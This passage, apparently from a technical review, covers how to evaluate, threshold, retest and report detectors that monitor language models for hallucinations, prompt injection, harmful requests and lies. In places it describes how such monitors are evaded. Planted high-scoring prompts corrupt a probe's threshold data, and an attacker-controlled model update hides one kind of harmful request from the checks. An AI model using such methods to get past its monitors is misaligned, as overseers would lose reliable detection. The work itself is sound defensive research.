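A developer who tests only on Llama-3.1-8B will pick PRISM, which leads by 0.01 on that model but scores 0.073 below the best detector on Qwen3-14B. With results for all four models, the developer would pick SAPLMA for the best mean score or the smallest maximum regret (the largest shortfall from the best detector on any model), and MIND for the best worst-case score.

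The mean is reasonable when the monitor will run on all the models, because a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. If 80% of the traffic goes to one model, that model should get 80% of the weight. The worst case suits a developer who must promise a minimum level of detection whichever model is in use. However, the hardest configuration can then determine the whole ranking, even if all the detectors do about equally badly there.

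Maximum regret avoids that weakness by comparing each detector with the best one available in the same configuration. It suits a developer who must commit to one detector before knowing the configuration. But the result depends on which other detectors are in the comparison. If the developer added a detector that scored 0.84 on Qwen3-14B and poorly elsewhere, SAPLMA's largest regret would rise to 0.100 and MIND's only to 0.057. The developer would then choose MIND, even though neither SAPLMA's nor MIND's scores had changed.

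None of these rules removes sampling error. SAPLMA's high score on Qwen3-8B depends heavily on one dataset, HotpotQA, which seems to have a very small test set. Without HotpotQA in the Qwen3-8B average, MIND would have the higher mean (0.780 against 0.775), and the two detectors' largest regrets would be almost equal (0.045 for MIND and 0.043 for SAPLMA). The evidence against PRISM is much stronger than the evidence for SAPLMA or MIND.

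### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

The chosen detector still needs a threshold, and the developer must set it on harmless examples that played no part in training. The simplest method puts the threshold at the highest score among n harmless examples, so that none of them raises an alarm. This goes wrong if the sample happens to miss the high-scoring harmless items. If a share α of all harmless items score above some level, the chance that none of the n examples does is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the developer needs

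n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives 29 examples for a 10% limit on false alarms, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The examples must be independent, so ten messages from one conversation don't count as ten examples. The calculation is part of Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) develops algorithms for it.

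With the minimum number of harmless examples, the threshold sits above all of them and may miss most bad items. More examples allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. The table shows how many alarms Gao could allow among the harmless calibration examples in four tests.

| Harmless cases | Alarms allowed, 5% limit | Alarms allowed, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |
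| 69 | 0 | 2 (2.9%) |
| 100 | 1 (1.0%) | 4 (4.0%) |
| 372 | 11 (3.0%) | 27 (7.3%) |

In the test with 23 cases, the monitor raised no alarms because Gao's procedure did not set a threshold. A reader could mistake this for a false-positive rate of zero.

Setting a threshold on enough examples still doesn't guarantee the intended false alarm rate. On AgentDojo, Gao tested a probe that reads a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations just before its next action and predicts whether the agent will carry out a planted instruction. Gao set the threshold for at most 10% false alarms, using 100 cases of ten attempts each, and calculated an upper bound of 8.9% on the true rate. On the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%.

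Chance is unlikely to explain the 14 false alarms. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, 14 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time, even allowing for random variation in the threshold. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the probe evidently gave harmless cases higher scores on the new tasks. No sample-size formula protects against this, so the developer should also count false alarms on a second set of harmless cases from the deployed system.

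The false-alarm rate can also be much higher on some tasks than it is overall. A text-based monitor in the same study had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall at the stricter threshold, but 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where all its correct detections also occurred.

The test set also needs enough bad examples to measure how much the monitor catches. At the 10% threshold, Gao's probe detected 20 of 38 successful attacks, or 53%. The 95% interval runs from 36% to 69%, which is too wide to distinguish the probe from another monitor that detects ten percentage points more.

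Developers should therefore compare detectors at the highest false-positive rate they can tolerate. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive threshold it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false positives. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that threshold. At the 5% threshold, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so it doesn't always help.

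### One configuration, many, or a combination

The most direct strategy is to test the candidates in the exact configuration planned for deployment and choose the best. The low agreement between datasets for hallucination scores and PIGuard's sharp drop in performance between benchmarks both support this. Agnimo and colleagues recommend choosing by task and validation results, within the limits of model access and computing budget. They present their findings as a guide to which scores to validate, not as a universal ranking. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for machine learning in general, also recommends the method that performs best on the task when there is only one task.

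Matching the configuration includes matching details that are easy to overlook, such as input length. In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, a standard attention probe missed 9.98% of short attack prompts and the AlphaEvolve design missed 9.74%, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have had no reason to prefer either one. On very long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.88% and the AlphaEvolve design missed 4.76%.

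The main drawback of this strategy is that it needs labelled data. Before launch there may be no real attacks to collect, so the developer has to build them, and these may differ from real ones. The result is also no longer reliable once the configuration changes.

A developer can instead look for a detector that performs well across many configurations. Some fields have such detectors. Horizon-Labs ranked first on both agent benchmarks for prompt injection, and *probly* finds that deep ensembles, which train several copies of a network and compare their predictions, are consistently among the best across its three tasks. But training several copies of a large language model would be very expensive.

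A detector can perform best overall without ranking first on any single test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues used as a judge, ranked first on none of their nine test sets but had the lowest weighted error overall. A developer with other priorities could get a different winner, because Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting thresholds. Choosing the best all-round detector requires a broad test, and the chosen detector may still do worse than the best one in a given configuration. This gap, called regret, was 0.043 for SAPLMA on Qwen3-14B.

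Combining detectors can work better than either strategy if their errors differ. UQLM, the toolkit Bouchard and Chauhan released with their 2025 paper, takes a weighted average of several scores and tunes the weights on graded answers. On answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six benchmarks. By F1, it beat the best single score on one benchmark, tied on two and fell slightly behind on three. But the best single score varied by benchmark, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use.

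A later study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), gives stronger support for combining scores. The researchers trained ensembles, which are small classifiers that take many scores as input, for four models and nine datasets. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one set of mathematics problems, it raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.898, while the gains on code were only 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers picked the best single score with hindsight, which favors the single score, but they also report the best of four ways of combining the scores, which helps the ensembles.

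Ensembles need little extra labelling. Simple ensembles reached most of their performance with 100 to 200 graded answers, which a developer would need anyway to choose a single score. The extra computation is a larger burden, because most of the useful scores compare ten extra answers to each question. Ensembles that use only token probabilities from one answer don't need those extra answers, but they beat the best single score of that kind in only 11 of 20 settings.

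Ensembles also depend on the configuration. Chauhan and colleagues trained an ensemble on one dataset and applied it to another from the same domain. It beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings and scored at most 0.03 lower than an ensemble trained on the target dataset. They did not test transfer from one model to another or from mathematics to factual questions, which are the changes that most often changed the ranking of single detectors.

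Combining similar detectors achieves little. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined the verdicts of several language models and got steadier results, but no combination beat the best single model on any measure, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes. In Gao's results, combining a text classifier with a probe helped on high-stakes messages but not on AgentDojo. On high-stakes messages at the 5% threshold, the classifier detected 37.8%, the probe 50.0% and the two together 64.2%. On AgentDojo, the combination caught one of 38 attacks, while each monitor alone caught two.

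A cascade combines detectors at a lower running cost by scoring every input with a probe and calling a judge model only when the score falls between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The intervals for most versions of the cascade overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

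A developer who plans to use a single stable configuration and has labelled data for it should test candidate monitors on that configuration, including an ensemble or a cascade. Performance across many configurations matters more when the developer expects frequent changes or can't collect labels for the planned system.

### When to test again

Gao treats a monitor's result as valid for a stated set of conditions, including what the monitor should predict, when it reads its input, and what counts as one case. If any condition changes, relying on the old result means assuming that it still holds. A new test can check that assumption, but not every change requires a full comparison.

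| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new version of the monitored model | For a probe, false alarms on stored harmless prompts first, then detection on labelled items; for other detectors, their scores on the new model's outputs |
| Temperature or other decoding settings | Detectors that compare samples or use token probabilities |
| A new tool, document type, language or input length | False alarms on the new text, and detection of bad items placed in it |
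| A judge's prompt or version | False alarms and detection |
| The definition of an error, or the unit for counting alarms | The whole comparison, including the choice of detector |

The last row covers changes that may not look technical, such as a product team letting its agent retry failed tasks. Retries change what the monitor has to judge, because one case can then include several attempts. Gao's text-based AgentDojo monitor caught 5 of 14 attacks at the 5% threshold when each case was a single attempt. When each case covered ten attempts and Gao reset the threshold to match, it caught 2 of 38.

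An unexplained rise or fall in the number of alarms should also trigger a test. After one Mistral update, a frozen probe raised far fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful prompts.

### The cost of testing

Developers can't test every configuration. Four models, five temperatures, ten prompts and six kinds of task already make 1,200 combinations. Dividing a fixed number of labelled answers among more configurations also makes each estimate less precise. Suppose a developer has 2,000 labelled answers, half of them wrong, and the detectors have AUROCs near 0.80. If all the answers come from one configuration, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01. If they are split evenly across 20 configurations, the standard error in each is about 0.04, which is larger than most of the gaps between leading detectors.

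A deployed system runs in only a few configurations, so it makes sense to test those first. The developer can then vary one thing at a time, starting with the changes that have reordered detectors most, such as a different kind of task or source of text. Switching the judge model that produces the labels changed the ranking much less. The developer can drop detectors early if they ranked near the bottom on every model, as HaloScope did in OpenHalDet.

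Comparing more detectors in the same configuration often takes little extra computing time. Li and colleagues stored each answer and its extra samples, along with the token probabilities and activations, and ran the detectors on the stored data. A second detector that compares samples can reuse them. The developer can also limit model access and search. For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues found that giving an auditor access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. With kinds of lie absent from the training data, access to more layers sometimes made the results worse.

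False-alarm tests are the easiest to run because they need no attacks. A developer who can collect 300 independent harmless cases from the real system can set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm limit, even if labelled attacks are too scarce to rank the detectors at that limit. A developer with too few harmless cases to set any threshold can send the highest-scoring cases to a reviewer each day, up to the number the reviewer has time to check, and build a calibration set from those that turn out to be harmless. This set will contain too many high scores, so the developer should add a random sample of ordinary cases before using it.

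## Reporting how results depend on configuration

Developers can rarely use published results to compare two hallucination detectors, because the original papers tested them on different monitored models and datasets. Li and colleagues list these models and datasets for every detector in OpenHalDet. TriviaQA, the most common dataset, appears in only 9 of the 17 entries. The table gives the entries for PRISM, SAPLMA, MIND, SEP and self-evaluation.

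| Detector | Monitored models | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat | True and false statements on six topics, and a second set covering several domains |
| SAPLMA | OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B | True and false statements on the same six topics, and statements that a language model wrote |
| MIND | Six models, including GPT-J-6B and Falcon-40B | The HELM benchmark |
| SEP | Mistral-7B, Phi-3 Mini and several Llama models | BioASQ, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD |
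| Self-evaluation | Anthropic models with about 0.8 to 52 billion parameters | TriviaQA, GSM8K, programming and arithmetic tasks, among others |

Only two of the ten possible pairs share a named dataset (PRISM with SAPLMA, and SEP with self-evaluation), and neither pair shares a listed model. The list leaves out prompts and decoding settings, which also differ between papers. For example, Farquhar and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers, while Taparia and colleagues used five. If one paper reports an AUROC 0.05 higher than another, the models, questions or settings could explain the gap as easily as the detectors.

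### One shared configuration or several

Li and colleagues respond by standardizing the test. Every detector scores the same stored answers, so none gains an advantage from getting easier ones. Researchers can add a new detector later and compare it with the old ones without rerunning them. Using all the labelled answers in one set-up also makes the comparison as precise as the labelling budget allows.

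Shared benchmark settings may suit some detectors better than others. OpenHalDet averages activations over all the tokens of an answer by default, which could put a probe at a disadvantage if the useful signal is in the last token. Every later paper that uses the benchmark inherits this choice, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Standard models also stop being typical. Li and colleagues cite download counts to show that their models are widely used, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they left out, was downloaded 14.2 million times in the month to May 7, 2026, more than any model they tested. They limit their conclusions to the models in the benchmark.

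Researchers can instead vary the configuration and report whether the detectors keep their order. A stable average is poor evidence that nothing has changed. Ganesh and colleagues point out that earlier researchers reworded hallucination benchmarks, found that accuracy hardly changed, and so never checked whether the answers to individual questions changed, as they often do on Med-HALT.

But a summary over many configurations depends on which ones the researchers included. For example, researchers who tested only moderate temperatures would have missed the large reversals on Mistral-7B. An average may also include configurations that nobody would deploy. If researchers vary different things in each paper, readers again can't compare the papers.

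It would probably be best for every paper to run the same shared configuration, plus a few clearly stated variations. OpenHalDet already varies the monitored model and the task, so its maintainers could add a second prompt or sampling temperature for part of the benchmark.

### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to know about a test, with entries for an invented comparison of three hallucination detectors.

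| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Monitored model | Example-8B-Chat, March 3 revision, 8-bit weights, the developer's own chat template |
| Answers under test | Greedy decoding, at most 256 tokens; 3% of answers reached the limit |
| Extra samples | Ten per question, top-p 0.9, temperature 1.0 or 0.2 |
| Prompts | System prompt, question format and judge instructions, all printed in full |
| Labelling rule | Wrong if any claim is false or unsupported; refusals left out (4% of answers) |
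| Labelling judge | Example-Judge 2, which agreed with human labels on 92% of 200 answers |
| Detectors | Disagreement between samples; a probe at layer 16, chosen on validation data; a judge model's probability of "wrong" |
| Thresholds | Set to flag 5% of 500 correct answers kept out of the test, separately for each configuration |
| Test set | 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers for each task |
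| Not tested | Other languages, longer answers, later model versions, attempts to evade detection |

The model's exact version matters because versions with similar names can differ greatly. A frozen probe's detection rate fell by half when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2. Shire and Kim compared the configuration files for each update they tested and found that, in this one, the developer had changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a 4,096-token limit on how far back each token could attend.

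The report should list decoding settings separately for the answers under test and for the extra samples, because the two sets of settings affect the comparison differently.

The source of the threshold data affects security as well as accuracy. Shire and Kim planted ten of a probe's highest-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 stored prompts that were supposed to be harmless, then reset the probe's threshold on the stored set. The reset probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts flags ten, and the planted prompts made up all ten. A report should therefore state who could write to the stored data.

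Evaluators should also report results separately for each kind of harm. In another experiment, Shire and Kim played an attacker who controls a model update and wants to hide one kind of harmful request. The attack worked for one of the three kinds they tried, in three of five runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false-positive rate gave any warning. They later added a test on labelled harmful prompts of each kind, and it detected the attack every time.

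The next table shows the share of wrong answers that each detector caught in the invented comparison. The τ values compare each row's ranking of the detectors with the ranking in the top row.

| Task and extra-sample temperature | Disagreement | Probe | Judge | Disagreement's lead over probe, in points (95% interval) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, 1.0 | 62% | 54% | 50% | 8 (5 to 11) | – |
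| Short questions, 0.2 | 60% | 54% | 50% | 6 (3 to 9) | 1 |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 58% | 53% | 55% | 5 (2 to 8) | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 0.2 | 48% | 53% | 55% | −5 (−8 to −2) | −1 |
| Lowest result | 48% | 53% | 50% | | |
| Largest regret, in points | 7 | 8 | 12 | | |

Temperature doesn't affect the results for the probe and the judge because they score the same greedy answers each time. Disagreement has the smallest maximum regret but also the lowest result in the table, so a developer who needs a guaranteed minimum would choose the probe. The intervals show that the reversal between disagreement and the probe is well established. The table has no interval for the judge's two-point lead over the probe on summaries, so a reader can't tell whether that lead is real. A full report would give an interval for every pair of detectors.

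A report should not rely on τ alone, because its value depends on which detectors are in the test. Suppose three of the six pairs among four good detectors reverse order between two configurations, which gives a τ of 0. If the researchers add four weak detectors that always finish last in the same order, only 3 of the 28 pairs reverse and τ rises to 0.79, but the ranking is still useless for choosing among the four good ones. Computing τ separately for the leading detectors avoids this problem.

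### Testing settings in combination

Changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes the least compute. In the invented comparison, the baseline is short questions at a temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement's lead over the probe from 8 points to 6, and switching to summaries reduces it from 8 to 5. Disagreement leads in all three configurations, so a researcher who stopped there would call the ranking stable and miss that the probe leads on summaries at a temperature of 0.2.

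If the two effects simply added up, the lead with both changes would be

8 + (6 − 8) + (5 − 8) = 3 points

The actual lead is −5, and the difference of −8 is the interaction between task and temperature. This could happen because samples vary less at low temperature and summaries of the same text already resemble one another, so the two changes together leave too little disagreement to measure.

Real detectors show interactions too. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, a high temperature hurt the Stacked detector on AmbigQA but seemed to help it on HotpotQA. In lie detection, rewording the question used for the Did-You-Lie probe had little effect on most models but a large effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

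Testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. With six factors and two settings for each:

| Design | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Baseline and one change at a time | 7 |
| The same, plus the four pairs most likely to interact | 11 |
| The same, plus all 15 pairs | 22 |
| Every combination | 64 |

Testing a few chosen pairs of factors is usually the best compromise. Factors are most likely to interact when they affect the quantity a detector measures, as task and sampling temperature do for detectors that compare samples. Answer length and the labelling rule are also likely to interact, as on RAGTruth, and so are the monitored model and the layer for probes.

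A researcher who doesn't know which pairs matter can use a screening design. For six factors with two settings each, six well-chosen configurations can include every pair of settings at least once. If the ranking reverses in one of them, it is unstable, but the researcher needs more targeted tests to find which settings caused the reversal.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a simple difference. Each interaction combines four measured leads, so its standard error is twice that of a single lead if the tests are independent. Matching the precision of a single lead therefore takes four times as many items in each configuration. It makes sense to spend the labelling budget on a few pairs rather than all 15.

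Changing several things at once without testing the combinations in between makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. The two phases of Shire and Kim's study differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format. Separating these effects would require testing the missing combinations, such as first-phase updates with prompts in chat format.

### Choosing the configurations in advance

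Varying the configuration gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result. Suppose a researcher compares their own detector with an equally good one in 20 independent configurations, using 95% intervals. Their detector has a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of showing a significant lead in at least one configuration. A paper that reported only that configuration would present a chance result as a real advantage.

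If researchers register the configurations, the detectors and the main measure before the test, readers can detect such selection by comparing the plan with the paper. Shire and Kim used a registered rule to choose the nine updates in their second phase before they had any scores for them. Their paper reports all 137 entries in the registry, of which 107 contained a prediction and 30 only named an outcome to record.

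Some of Shire and Kim's registered predictions failed. They predicted that after realigning the activations, the false-positive rate would still be off by more than a factor of 1.5 in at least six of the nine cases in each group. This held for ridge regression, but with the Procrustes method, two of the three groups had only four and three such cases. They also predicted that no single attacker could evade both the AUROC check and the check on the estimated false-positive rate, but their own attack on the model update evaded both. Without the registry, they could have left out both predictions without readers knowing.

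The registry also separates tested predictions from results that the researchers noticed along the way. The second group includes the largest rise in false positives, which came after the Mistral base update. The paper labels this rise "descriptive". It is a valid measurement, but it didn't confirm a prediction.

Registration can't prevent a researcher from choosing favourable configurations at the start. Someone who suspects that a detector fails at low temperatures can register a test that covers only temperatures of 0.5 and above. Readers therefore need the list of untested configurations even when the study was registered.

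### What companies disclose about their monitors

Readers of a company's report on its own monitors usually can't repeat the tests, so they depend on what the company discloses. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. It discusses monitoring that reviews activity afterwards separately from measures that block actions, and has sections on evaluations of the automated monitoring and on important limitations. The separation is useful because the two kinds of monitor need different thresholds. A false alarm from a blocking monitor interrupts someone's work, while one from a later review only takes up a reviewer's time.

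METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relying solely on Anthropic's internal version. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

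Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that impression, but they did not test the monitors themselves and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. For an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

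The difference between the public and internal versions suggests adding examples of what the monitor missed to the list. These examples changed METR's view, and a table of detection rates might not have changed outsiders' view in the same way. A company that can't publish the examples can at least state that it has withheld some and whether they make the monitor look better or worse.

A company should also state which traffic a monitor covered and for how long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and that its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk became retroactively worse. A detector's test results don't show how much protection it provides while it isn't working as intended.

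OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra follows one item on the list, because it separately reports how easy the model is to monitor under adversarial and non-adversarial conditions.

Companies have good reason not to publish everything in the list, because an attacker who knows a judge's exact prompt and threshold can rewrite an attack until it passes. The risk is much smaller for the number of test cases, the labelling rule, the intervals and the list of untested configurations. A company could publish those and give the prompts and thresholds to outside reviewers, who could then state whether the public figures describe the deployed monitor.
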